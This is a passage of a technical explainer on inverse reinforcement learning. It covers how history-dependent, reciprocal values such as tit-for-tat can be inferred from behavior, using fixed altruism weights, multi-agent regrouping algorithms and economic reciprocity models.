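# Modeling Reciprocity and History-Dependent Values When Inferring Rewards from Behavior

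## Reward inference and the problem of reciprocal behavior

Reward inference means estimating what an agent values from its observed behavior. The observer looks for a reward function, a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes, under which the agent's sequence of choices makes sense. Most of the methods belong to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. Economists have a parallel tradition called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both and shows that they arrived at nearly the same equations.

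Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and searches for behavior that earns as much of it as possible. The ordinary approach works well for chess, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, but nobody can easily write down such numbers for cleaning a table. IRL starts from examples of the behavior and works back to the reward. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Economists want the reward for a slightly different purpose, to predict what people would do under conditions that nobody has tried. One group used Danish car buyers' behavior under some of the world's highest taxes on new cars to estimate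 the buyers' preferences, then computed what they would buy if the tax fell.

Many of us treat other people according to how they have behaved, whereas scenery does nothing that a driver might want to reciprocate. An observer who wants to know how much a person cares about others can either include this responsiveness in the person's values, or treat the values as fixed and explain the responsiveness some other way.

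### From choices to rewards

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state $s$ and the agent picks an action $a$. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $R$ assigns a number to the state and action. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The observer sees the policy, or a sample of it, and tries to infer $R$.

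To get from one to the other, the observer has to assume something about how values turn into choices. Perfect optimization is the simplest assumption and a poor one, since people make mistakes. A common replacement is Boltzmann rationality, on which better actions are exponentially more likely. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

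$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. The parameter $\beta$ sets how noisy the agent's choices are. With $\beta$ near zero the agent picks almost at random, and with a large $\beta$ it almost always takes the best action. If there are two actions and one is worth 1 more than the other, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% at $\beta = 5$.

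The formula does not specify where the noise comes from. An early Bayesian version of IRL treats it as error. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economists' models, the person makes no error and acts on passing considerations that the observer cannot see. An odd choice may therefore be a mistake or have a reason that is missing from the data.

The observer also does not have to settle on a single reward function. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treat the task as a statistical version of asking people what they prefer. Their method starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it as the observer sees more actions.

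Some of that spread never goes away, because several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data. The reward is then not identifiable from that kind of data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions each kind of data leaves possible. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives some reasons for the problem. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is compatible with any behavior. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which policy is best. And some behavior is optimal under two quite different rewards.

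In a world with ten states and two actions, a policy consists of ten free numbers, one probability per state. Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns to infer from those ten numbers, covering the reward, the discount factor and the agent's beliefs about what its actions lead to.

A less obvious ambiguity matters more for prediction. Adding a bonus to any reward function for entering certain states, and subtracting a matching amount for leaving them, doesn't change behavior because the additions cancel along every path. But the matching amounts are calculated from the transition probabilities. If those probabilities change, the terms stop canceling, and two reward functions that previously led to the same behavior begin to lead to different actions. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for the standard models of choice, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the observer uses the learned reward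 in the environment where they learned it, but the reward is not guaranteed to transfer to a new one. They also find that a mild mistake about the agent's discount factor or the transition probabilities can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

### Ana, Ben and Cal

A simple game shows how these problems apply to reciprocity. In each round, two players decide independently whether to help each other. A player who helps loses 1 and gives the other player 3, so each comes out 2 ahead if both help, and both get 0 if neither does. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin et al., 2024) uses this "donation game" as its main case of the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the partner does, a player is better off by 1 in that round if they refuse, yet both players prefer mutual help to mutual refusal. When the same two players play many rounds, the game becomes a repeated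 prisoner's dilemma, the main theoretical framework for studying reciprocity.

Ana plays ten rounds with Ben and ten with Cal. Nobody tells the players beforehand that the tenth round is the last. Ana uses tit-for-tat, which means she helps in the first round and then copies what her partner did in the previous round. According to the review *Game theory in biology*, the strategy appears briefly in a 1965 book by Rapoport and Chammah about pairs of university students playing the game. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* recounts how tit-for-tat became famous by winning a computer tournament to which Robert Axelrod had invited experts to submit strategies.

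Ben always helps, so Ana helps him in all 10 rounds, and each of them finishes with 20. Cal never helps. Ana helps him in the first round, sees him refuse, and refuses in the remaining nine. She finishes with −1 and he finishes with 3. Real players behave in more complicated ways, and Glynatsi and colleagues point out that people often take more than the last round into account. The simple example is still useful because even its record of behavior can be interpreted in several ways.

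### What a reward can depend on

The first difficulty lies in the word "Markov". A process has the Markov property when the present state and action contain everything relevant to what comes next. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis state it for the environment:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_1,\dots,s_t,\, a_1,\dots,a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

A reward is likewise Markov if it depends only on the current state and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed with such a reward. In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction will do. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward ranks the four policies that do this strictly above all the others, because the position and current move do not include the direction of the previous move.

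Ana's case is similar. Suppose the observer describes every round by the same state, "a round with a partner". The model must then assign helping the same reward after a kindness as after a snub. No amount of data will change that, because the state doesn't record which came before.

The remedy is to store the relevant past in the state, which here means the partner's last move (none yet, helped or refused). A reward defined on this larger state is Markov again, and it can make helping worthwhile after help but not after refusal. *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation in Cluttered Environments* (2025) applies the same remedy to a navigating robot. The paper proves that its reward, which depends on the path so far, is incompatible with the original state. It then adds a running summary of the path to the state, so that any two histories that lead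 to the same enlarged state and the same action earn the same reward. Reward machines are a general tool for this, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as keeping just enough memory for the purpose.

A reward can also depend on the entire history. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines such a reward as a function $r_t(O_{1:t}, A_{1:t})$ of every observation and action up to the present step. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Each round of Ana's game has four possible outcomes, so by the start of round ten a single pair of players could have any of $4^9 = 262{,}144$ histories, and no observer will see more than a few of them. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason to stay with Markov rewards.

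So someone has to choose which parts of the history to include in the state, and that choice is already a hypothesis about Ana. If the state includes the partner's name, the observer can learn that she values Ben's welfare and not Cal's. If it includes the partner's last move instead, the observer can learn that she values the welfare of whoever has just helped her. In rounds two to ten, which account for 18 of the 20 observations, Ben has always just helped and Cal has always just refused, so both descriptions fit equally well. Only the observations from the two opening rounds could be used to distinguish them.

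### Kinds of reciprocity

Direct reciprocity means treating a partner according to how that partner treated you, as Ana does. Indirect reciprocity means treating someone according to how they treated third parties, which people usually learn through reputation. If Ana refused Cal in the first round because she had heard that he never helped Ben, that would be indirect reciprocity.

Reciprocity can also be classified by motive. Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, calls it intrinsic when it is a property of a person's preferences. Such a person will give something up to reward kindness or punish unkindness, even when no future interaction is possible. Reciprocity is instrumental when someone behaves the same way because they expect to benefit, either by maintaining a valuable relationship or by earning a useful reputation. Reuben and Suetens, in *Instrumental Reciprocity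 as an Error*, define instrumental reciprocity as returning cooperation only if there is future interaction. Some authors call the intrinsic kind "strong" and the instrumental kind "weak".

People can be generous without reciprocating. *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2014) compares altruism, backward-looking intrinsic reciprocity and forward-looking instrumental reciprocity as competing explanations of the same sacrifices.

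### Four explanations of one record

Ana's record can be interpreted in at least four ways. Sobel illustrates this kind of ambiguity with an invented executive called Paul, who loses his job after more than ten years and sabotages the company's files until someone catches him six months later. Paul may always have disliked his boss, Marsha, and held back only while she could fire him. His regard for her may have changed when she fired him. Or he may expect future employers to treat a man with his reputation more carefully.

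**Partner-specific weights.** Ana's reward in a round is her own payoff plus her partner's payoff times a weight $w$, which differs between Ben and Cal. Taking each round by itself, helping costs her 1 and adds $3w$, so it is worth doing when $w$ is above one third. Ben's weight is above one third and Cal's is below it, which explains why she treats them differently; a single weight could not. Under this model, her one act of help to Cal is noise. At $\beta = 5$, a weight of about 0.19 makes her help him one time in ten on average. That one act is equally likely to fall in any round, so it had only a one-in-ten chance of falling in the first, where tit-for-tat would put it.

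**A reward that changes with treatment.** The weight Ana puts on another person's payoff can depend on how that person last treated her. Suppose it is 0.6 when they first meet and after the person helps her, and 0 after a refusal. Helping is then worth $3 \times 0.6 - 1 = 0.8$ to her at a first meeting or after being helped, and −1 after a refusal, so she plays tit-for-tat. This explanation doesn't rely on slips or on the future. It is intrinsic reciprocity written as a history-dependent reward. In Sobel's version the weight can fall below zero, and Ana would then give up some of her own payoff to make Cal worse off.

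If Ana is a **selfish planner**, she gives no weight to anyone else's payoff and helps only as an investment. She pays 1 now to keep receiving 3 in the next round, which is worthwhile if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the next round happens and that her help secures the return. She must therefore believe that Ben would stop helping if she did. In fact he would not, and she could have gained 30 from him instead of 20 by refusing every time, but she never refused and so never found out. Her first payment to Cal was a trial that brought nothing back. Sobel says explicitly that in accounts of this type, history changes a player's expectations about behavior but not the player's preferences.

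**Constant values with changing beliefs.** Ana cares about other people according to a fixed principle, for instance that the welfare of decent people matters a lot and the welfare of selfish people matters little. When she meets Cal, she does not know which he is. She gives him the benefit of the doubt, he refuses, and she concludes that he is probably selfish. Sobel describes a model of this type by the economist David Levine, in which people put more weight on the payoffs of altruistic people and have to infer from behavior who is altruistic. Selfish planning also combines constant values with changing beliefs, but those beliefs are about what a partner will do in return rather than what sort of person he is.

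### Where the explanations come apart

Suppose play continues after round ten and Cal begins to help. If Ana has a fixed low weight for him, she keeps refusing, apart from slips. If her reward depends on his last move, she helps him in the next round. If she is selfish, she has to work out why he changed. She will help if she thinks this will keep him helping, but if she decides that he now helps regardless, she will take his 3 without helping him in return.

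If Ana is judging Cal's character, how quickly her opinion changes depends on her evidence. Suppose she thinks decent people help in 90% of rounds and selfish people in 10%. Each refusal then divides the odds that Cal is decent by nine, and each act of help multiplies them by nine. After ten refusals, he needs ten acts of help to restore the original odds. Her opinion would recover faster if she thought people could reform, and at the limit her behavior would be very hard to distinguish from that of someone whose reward depends on how they were recently treated.

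Now suppose instead that, before the players choose, somebody announces that this round is the last. With Cal, the announcement makes no difference to what we can infer, because every version of Ana was going to refuse him anyway. With Ben, the selfish Ana now refuses because there are no later rounds for her to benefit from, while the others still help because their reasons never depended on a next round. This is also why the example needs an unannounced ending. If a selfish player knew from the start that there were exactly ten rounds, and expected her partner to reason as she does, she would see that helping in round ten gains her nothing, so helping in round nine gains her nothing either, and so on back to the first round.

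| Explanation | Cal starts helping after ten refusals | Ana learns that this round with Ben is the last |
|---|---|---|
| Partner-specific weights | She keeps refusing, apart from slips | She helps |
| Reward that changes with treatment | She helps in the next round | She helps |
| Selfish planning | She helps only if she expects it to keep his help coming | She refuses |
| Constant values, changing beliefs | She helps once she has seen enough to think him decent | She helps |

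These predictions come from the simplest version of each account, and other versions may predict something different. A history-dependent reward might depend on the last five rounds, or on whether Cal had any choice. Sobel, for example, expects Paul to be less vengeful if he thinks Marsha had to fire him. A selfish Ana might help Ben in the last round because a future partner is watching. Sobel notes that it is easy to reject a model but nearly impossible to reject an approach.

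Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues that an observer who sees an agent in two environments with sufficiently different transition laws can recover its reward up to a constant. A reformed Cal and an announced last round are both changes of environment, but the proof does not show that enough such changes would settle which account of Ana is right. It assumes that the observer already has the right description of the state and the right model of how the agent chooses, and the accounts of Ana differ on both. Learning the model of choice from the same data does not obviously help. Skalse and Abate cite impossibility theorems by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that a learner that favors simple explanations and tries to infer both an agent's rewards and its way of choosing from a single stream of behavior will always find degenerate solutions among the candidates.

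## Learning one fixed weight on other people's payoffs

The simplest way to include concern for others in a reward is to give each person a single weight on everyone else's payoff. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) shows how to learn that weight from behavior. Its method treats a change of partners as a change of environment.

When $n$ agents interact in a group, the reward of agent $i$ is

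$$R_i = r_i + \lambda_i\,\bar{r}_{-i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own reward, apart from any concern for others. (The paper calls this reward "intrinsic", a use of the word unrelated to intrinsic reciprocity.) The second term is the average of the other agents' own rewards, $\bar{r}_{-i}$, multiplied by the altruism level $\lambda_i$. An agent with $\lambda_i = 0$ is selfish. At 1 it cares as much about the others' average as about its own reward, and at −1 it values a drop in their average as much as an equal gain of its own. In a group of $n$ agents, the game is zero-sum if everyone is at −1. If everyone is at $n-1$, they all pursue the sum of the group's own rewards.

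With two players, this is the same formula that gave Ana separate weights for Ben and Cal, except that $\lambda$ now depends only on Ana. Villin and Dimitrakakis explicitly assume that an agent's altruism level does not depend on who it interacts with. They say this assumption captures general social tendencies, keeps the setting simple, and can be relaxed.

Measurements in people cast doubt on the assumption of one fixed weight. Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, asked participants to name ten people they knew, from family to adversaries, and to divide hypothetical payoffs between themselves and each of them. Among the 30 participants who passed the attention checks, the average weight was 0.86 for the closest person and −0.86 for the most distant. Qi and colleagues therefore treat $\lambda$ as specific to a pair of people, and they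 suggest using their measure to track how it changes as partners build a history of reciprocation.

Researchers who model traffic have raised other objections. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) criticizes models that apply one weight to another driver's whole reward, because drivers usually can't know where the other car is going and so can care only about things like its safety and comfort. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) recalculates the weight on self versus other at every moment of an encounter between a pedestrian and a vehicle, based on how the two are moving. This weight varies with the present situation but not with who gave way last time.

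### What a change of partners adds

Villin and Dimitrakakis extend Boltzmann rationality to groups using the quantal response equilibrium from game theory, in which each agent's choices take into account how the others actually play. The model assumes everyone already responds correctly to everyone else, so it can't represent Ana while she is still learning what Cal is like.

They first prove that even an observer who knows every agent's altruism level cannot recover the agents' own rewards from one group's behavior, because bonuses for entering and leaving states can still cancel out, as they do for a single agent.

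To Ana, however, her partner is part of the environment, because what happens after her move depends on what the partner does. A new partner therefore changes her transition probabilities. A candidate reward may explain her behavior with one partner but not the other, in which case the observer can discard it. With three agents in a two-player game, the observer can watch up to three pairs instead of one. For larger groups, one extra agent is enough to form three groups in which everyone appears at least twice.

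By the main theorem, if each agent appears in two groups that behave differently enough, the observer can identify every altruism level exactly and every agent's own reward up to a constant. The test for "differently enough" is the rank of a matrix with one row of blocks per action. Each row places $I - \gamma T$ for one group beside $I - \gamma T$ for the other, where $T$ holds the transition probabilities that the agent faces in that group under that action. With $|S|$ states, the matrix must have rank $2|S| - 1$, which is one below the maximum, so that only a constant shift in the reward is undetermined.

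To see why this works, imagine an observer who has the wrong $\lambda$ for Ana and tries to hide the mistake. Villin and Dimitrakakis go through the possible hiding places:

- The observer could alter Ana's expected future reward. The rank condition permits only a constant shift there, and the mistake varies from state to state.
- They could alter Ana's own reward. The same alteration would have to work in both groups, but $\lambda$ multiplies different people's rewards in each.
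- They could rescale what the others want. But the others also appear in two groups, and the rescaling would change their predicted behavior.

The theorem assumes exact equilibrium behavior and a known amount of noise. Villin and Dimitrakakis concede that the rank condition is hard to check in practice and that an observer cannot freely choose agents to satisfy it. They therefore use regrouping as evidence in two Bayesian algorithms, which return a range of plausible rewards.

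### Two algorithms and their tests

The direct reward posterior (DRP) proposes a set of rewards and altruism levels, computes the equilibrium they imply in each group, and scores the proposal by the probability of the observed actions under that equilibrium. It then moves the proposal toward a better score, adds random noise and repeats. The accepted proposals approximate the posterior. The method is slow because each proposal requires computing an equilibrium for every group.

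The policy-oriented reward posterior (PORP) works in two steps. It first estimates each group's policies from the recorded actions, without considering rewards at all. It then gives each candidate reward $R$ a weight proportional to

$$P(R)\, e^{-c\,\Delta_R(\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is an estimated policy, $P(R)$ is the prior probability of the reward and $\Delta_R(\pi)$ measures how far the policy is from optimal under that reward. The constant $c$ sets how strictly the observer believes that the agents are nearly optimal. One version of $\Delta$ measures how much an agent could gain by switching to its best response. A cheaper version, the policy stability gap, compares what each agent does with the Boltzmann response it would make to the others. Neither version requires the agents to be in equilibrium.

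The first test used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. The algorithms received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or spread over the four groups of three that four agents can form. Two existing methods, MAMQL and MAAIRL, were also given the altruism formula but could learn from only one group. Random guessing would produce an error of 1.

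| Method | Error in altruism level, four groups | Error in altruism level, one group |
|---|---|---|
| PORP, policy stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| PORP, best-response gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| DRP | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | not applicable | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | not applicable | 3.313 |

Regrouping cut the best method's error by a factor of about 15. It made much less difference for DRP, which did well even with one group. But DRP took 6,200 seconds with four groups, compared with 384 seconds for the best version of PORP, and it became less reliable in four-player games.

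The second test was a simulated kitchen based on the cooking video game Overcooked. Two of three chefs worked each shift. One chef was rewarded for delivering soup, one for cooking it and one for both. All were slightly antisocial, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. After learning from 1,000 recordings, each algorithm supplied an AI partner for one of the chefs. Villin and Dimitrakakis could set this partner's altruism from −8 to 8, and they compared the chef's results with those from a partner given the true rewards. The average error was 0.025 for PORP with three groups, 0.330 with one group and 0.450 for MAMQL. When they raised the MAMQL partner's altruism, the chef did no better and sometimes did worse, because the partner was trying to help based on a wrong estimate of the chef's rewards.

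Both tests used simulated agents whose altruism levels stayed the same in every group, so the results show that the algorithms can recover a fixed weight when one exists. Other researchers have begun to apply multi-agent reward inference to recorded social behavior. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *MA-UITD*, infer a separate reward for each agent in social foraging and find that leaders' rewards differ from followers'. They point out that choices reflect both an agent's preferences and its expectations of others, which is the same difficulty that arises when Ana plans selfishly.

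### A weight learned from people

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used IRL to learn altruistic behavior from 300 US adults, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. They too used a version of Overcooked. Each participant cooked onion soup for 60 seconds in one half of a kitchen while a computer-controlled player cooked in the other. The participant started in the half where the onions were close to the stove. The other player had to walk much farther, and signaled for help whenever it passed the counter between the halves empty-handed. The participant could put an onion on the counter for the other player, but then had less time to make their own soups.

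In this first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. In the second round, everyone moved to the disadvantaged side, where half met a player that gave them onions and half met one that never did. Everyone then returned to the easy side for a third round. Those who had received help shared about twice as much as in the first round, while the others' sharing hardly changed. The experiment does not establish whether the helped participants were returning a favor or had picked up a habit from the other player.

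The researchers trained the IRL models on the first round only. They extracted 2,958 episodes in which a participant picked up an onion and put it down, 476 of which ended with sharing. The algorithm adjusted the reward given by a small neural network until an agent trained on that reward visited the same situations about as often as the participants had. On a scale where an onion in one's own pot is worth 1, the learned reward for an onion in the other player's hands was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group.

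In six new kitchen layouts, the agent trained on Latino participants still put a higher relative value on sharing than the agent trained on White participants. The researchers then applied the learned values to a game about donating money, replacing "onion" with "resource" by hand, and the Latino-trained agent donated more. They did not have people play the donation game, so this prediction is untested.

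Some of the gap between the groups (0.27 against 0.08) may reflect gender. Men shared more than women in the first round, and 48% of the Latino participants were men, against 22% of the White participants. Oliveira and colleagues report that the group difference in behavior remained significant after they controlled for gender, but they trained the reward models on each group's data as a whole.

The third round is the larger problem for a fixed weight. Receiving help for one minute roughly doubled sharing, which is proportionally at least as big as the difference between the cultural groups. The learned reward cannot represent this effect because its input is 18 numbers describing positions, directions and who has an onion, and none of them records whether the other player has ever helped.

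### Fitting the model to Ana

Ana's record shows what happens when a fixed-weight model meets someone who responds to treatment. Suppose the observer knows the payoffs, takes each round by itself and wants to learn only her altruism level. Helping costs her 1 and gives her partner 3, so the Boltzmann rule becomes

$$P(\text{help}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta(3\lambda - 1)\big)}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the partner or the round, so the model predicts the same chance of help every time. The best fit matches Ana's overall rate of 11 in 20, or 55%. At $\beta = 5$ this gives $\lambda \approx 0.35$, just above the one third at which helping breaks even. A different $\beta$ would change the estimate of $\lambda$ but leave the prediction at 55%. Ana helped Ben 100% of the time and Cal 10%, so the model's description of her as almost indifferent about helping doesn't fit her behavior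 with either of them.

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the whole record, and values closer to zero are better. For the single weight it is

$$11 \ln 0.55 + 9 \ln 0.45 \approx -13.8$$

With one weight per partner, the model can match both rates:

$$10 \ln 1 + \ln 0.1 + 9 \ln 0.9 \approx -3.3$$

A weight of 1 for Ben already makes help 99.995% likely at $\beta = 5$. The second weight makes the record about 37,000 times more probable. Adding it raises the log-likelihood by 10.5, while the Bayesian information criterion, a standard penalty for extra parameters, would subtract only about 1.5.

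Now suppose Cal helps in every round from 11 to 20. Ana refuses in round 11, because she is copying what he did in round 10, and then helps nine times in a row. Her partner-specific weight for Cal still predicts a 10% chance of help in each round. Its log-likelihood for these ten rounds is about −20.8, far worse than the −6.9 from guessing by coin toss. Refitting doesn't solve the problem. Ana has now helped Cal in 10 of 20 rounds, so his new weight is exactly one third and the model predicts a 50% chance of help in every round. That is too high for the first ten rounds, when she helped once, and too low for the last ten, when she helped nine times.

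Two weights can fit all 30 rounds almost perfectly if the observer assigns them by recent behavior rather than by partner, using one for partners who have just refused and the other for everybody else. This is expected, since Ana's behavior comes from tit-for-tat, but it shows that the number of parameters did not limit the partner-specific model's fit.

### The case for fixed weights

Real people behave less consistently than Ana, and a model that can represent every variation in their behavior may mostly learn noise. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes three properties for judging a model, and a fixed weight does well on two.

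A model's completeness is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess that it delivers. On Ana's first 20 rounds, the single weight has zero completeness because it predicts a constant 55%, the same as the naive guess. Using a separate weight for each partner raises completeness to about 76%, measured by log-likelihood.

Restrictiveness is how much a model rules out. A model with a separate weight for every possible history could fit any record, so the observer would learn nothing from a good fit. Liang gives an example from research on risk. A popular version of prospect theory predicts people's valuations of simple lotteries very well, but it scores only 0.28 for restrictiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, so its success may partly reflect its flexibility. A single $\lambda$ is much easier to refute, because it implies that Ana treats everyone alike when the payoffs are the same,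 and watching her with two partners is enough to show that she doesn't.

The third property is portability, which is how well a model fitted in one setting predicts behavior in another. Since $\lambda$ is an exchange rate between payoffs, it applies in any setting with payoffs. An observer who has learned that a person's $\lambda$ is 0.35 in the donation game can predict that the same person will probably pay 2 to give somebody 10, because $0.35 \times 10 = 3.5$, which is more than 2.

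Some evidence suggests that models with few parameters transfer better. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) fitted theories of risk-taking and flexible machine-learning algorithms to one group of people and used them to predict another. The algorithms were slightly better within most groups. Across groups, prospect theory's error was usually between 1.02 and 2.62 times the best achievable error, while the error of a random forest (an average over many decision trees) ranged from 1.02 to 6.42 times. Prospect theory's advantage disappeared when both groups had faced the same lotteries, so it came from extrapolating to new choices.

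All this is a better argument for small models than for fixed weights, because a history-dependent reward can be small too. The one that fits Ana has two parameters, no matter how many people she meets. A partner-specific model needs another parameter for each person and makes no prediction about a stranger. Andrews and colleagues studied lotteries rather than social choices, and did not compare fixed weights with simple reciprocal ones. A fixed weight seems easiest to defend when there is little history to respond to, as in the first round of the onion game.

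### When the weight responds to the group

Regrouping identifies a fixed weight because the weight stays the same while the group changes. The proof uses this to show that a mistake in Ana's own reward can't hide a wrong $\lambda$, because the same wrong $\lambda$ would have to apply in both groups. If her weight can differ between groups, each group she joins adds an unknown and the theorem no longer applies, though the algorithms will still return an estimate.

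That estimate depends on Ana's mix of partners. Suppose she plays ten rounds each with nine partners like Ben and one like Cal. She helps in 91 of the 100 rounds, and at $\beta = 5$ the best single weight is 0.49. If one partner is like Ben and nine are like Cal, she helps in 19 rounds, and the best weight is 0.24. An observer would therefore predict that she helps a stranger 91% of the time in the first case and 19% in the second, although she follows the same rule in both. Observing more rounds with the same mix of partners would only make the observer more confident in the estimate.

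A different error can appear if the observer also has to infer what the partners want. With one $\lambda$ for everybody, the observer needs another explanation for why Ana treats Ben and Cal differently, and may infer that Cal benefits less from help. Suppose the observer correctly believes that helping Ben lowers Ana's payoff by 1 and raises his by 3, and settles on $\lambda = 0.64$, which makes her help him 99% of the time. To explain why she helps Cal only 10% of the time, the observer must then infer that help raises Cal's payoff by about 0.9, when the true figure is 3. Cal's own behavior may even seem to confirm the mistake, because he keeps refusing even when he loses Ana's help as a result, as a person with little use for help would. An AI partner that relied on this estimate would withhold help from Cal even if its designers had told it to value his welfare as much as its own, because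 it would conclude that helping him lowers its payoff by more than it raises his.

Such errors could be large, because Skalse and Abate (2024) find in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that IRL is sensitive to mistakes in the observer's model.

An observer can detect the problem by estimating $\lambda$ separately in each group. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, Ana's weight is probably not fixed. But a change of group usually changes both who her partners are and what they have done, so to tell which she is responding to, the observer needs to see the same partner behave differently, as Cal does when he reforms. Villin and Dimitrakakis list altruism that depends on past states and actions among the extensions they would like to see.

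## Utility functions that respond to kind and unkind treatment

Since the early 1990s, economists have modeled altruism that depends on past actions, which is the extension Villin and Dimitrakakis would like to see. Most of these economic models keep the fixed-weight formula but let the weight vary with the other person's character, actions, or intentions, depending on the model.

People can also care about how payoffs are divided, regardless of who caused the division. Economists call this a distributional concern, and it is easy to mistake for reciprocity. If Ben gives Ana 3 and she ends up richer than he is, she may give some back because she dislikes being ahead. She would do the same if she had won the money in a lottery. An experiment on reciprocity therefore needs two situations with the same payoffs in which only the partner's earlier conduct differs. It also has to rule out a next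 round, since otherwise Ana may give money back so that Ben will give again.

### Character and conduct

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, proposed the model mentioned earlier, in which altruistic people's payoffs get more weight. Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad (2005), in *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, give a two-player version, which amounts to

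$$u = m + \frac{a_i + \rho\, a_j}{1+\rho}\; y$$

Here $m$ is the person's own payoff and $y$ is the other's. The term $a_i$ is the person's own altruism and $a_j$ is the person's current estimate of the other's altruism, both between −1 and 1. The parameter $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the other's altruism matters. When $\rho = 0$, the weight on $y$ is fixed.

Suppose Ana's own altruism is 0.3, $\rho = 0.5$, and she estimates Ben's altruism at 0.6 and Cal's at −0.3. Her weight on Ben's payoff is then $(0.3 + 0.3)/1.5 = 0.4$, and her weight on Cal's is $(0.3 - 0.15)/1.5 = 0.1$. Helping is worthwhile when the weight is above one third, so she helps Ben and refuses Cal.

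Cal's refusals matter in this model only as evidence about him. If a computer had made his choices, Ana would learn nothing about him from them and her weight wouldn't change. She could also learn about him from how he treats Ben, so a model of this type covers indirect as well as direct reciprocity, as Malmendier, te Velde and Weber (2014) point out in *Rethinking Reciprocity*.

Cox and colleagues leave character out of their own model. What the other person does changes an "emotional state" $\theta$, and $\theta$ sets the weight:

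$$u = \frac{1}{q}\left(m^{q} + \theta\, y^{q}\right)$$

Positive values of $\theta$ correspond to gratitude and negative values to resentment. With $q = 1$, the formula is $m + \theta y$. With a lower $q$, a person will pay $\theta\,(m/y)^{1-q}$ to raise the other's payoff by 1, so the amount also depends on who is richer. At $q = 0.5$, someone with four times as much as the other person will pay twice what they would if the two had equal amounts. The model can therefore represent distributional concerns through $q$ separately from reciprocity through $\theta$.

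The emotional state rises with the other person's status (a partner who earned their role may get more consideration than one who was lucky) and with a reciprocity variable $r$. This variable is the highest payoff that the first mover's choice lets the second mover secure, minus a neutral benchmark. The difference can then be divided by the gap between the best and worst payoffs the first mover could have let the second mover secure. If Ben moves first in the donation game, his help lets Ana secure 3 and his refusal lets her secure 0. With a benchmark of 1.5, dividing by the gap of 3 gives an $r$ of +0.5 after help and −0.5 after refusal. Setting $\theta = 0.3 + 0.6r$ then gives weights of 0.6 and 0, the same as in Ana's history-dependent reward. At a first meeting, however, $r$ is 0 and the weight is 0.3, which is slightly too low for Ana to open with help as tit-for-tat does.

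An observer can calculate $r$ from the rules of the game and Ben's move, but needs to know what else Ben could have done. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011), in *On the Nature of Reciprocity*, report an example from an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The researchers varied the alternatives to an offer that favored the proposer. The share of responders who rejected this offer was 44.4% when the proposer could have offered an equal split, 18% when the proposer had no alternative, and 8.9% when the only alternative was even more unequal. These people would look inconsistent to an observer who saw only the offers and the responses.

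### When kindness depends on beliefs

Rabin, in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993), starts from the idea that people like to help those who are helping them and hurt those who are hurting them. For Ana, his utility function is

$$U = \pi + \tilde f_B\,(1 + f_A)$$

where $\pi$ is her own payoff, $f_A$ is her kindness to Ben, and $\tilde f_B$ is how kind she believes he is being to her. Rabin measures kindness against the midpoint between the most and the least that a player could give the other, leaving aside options that are worse for both, and scales it by the range.

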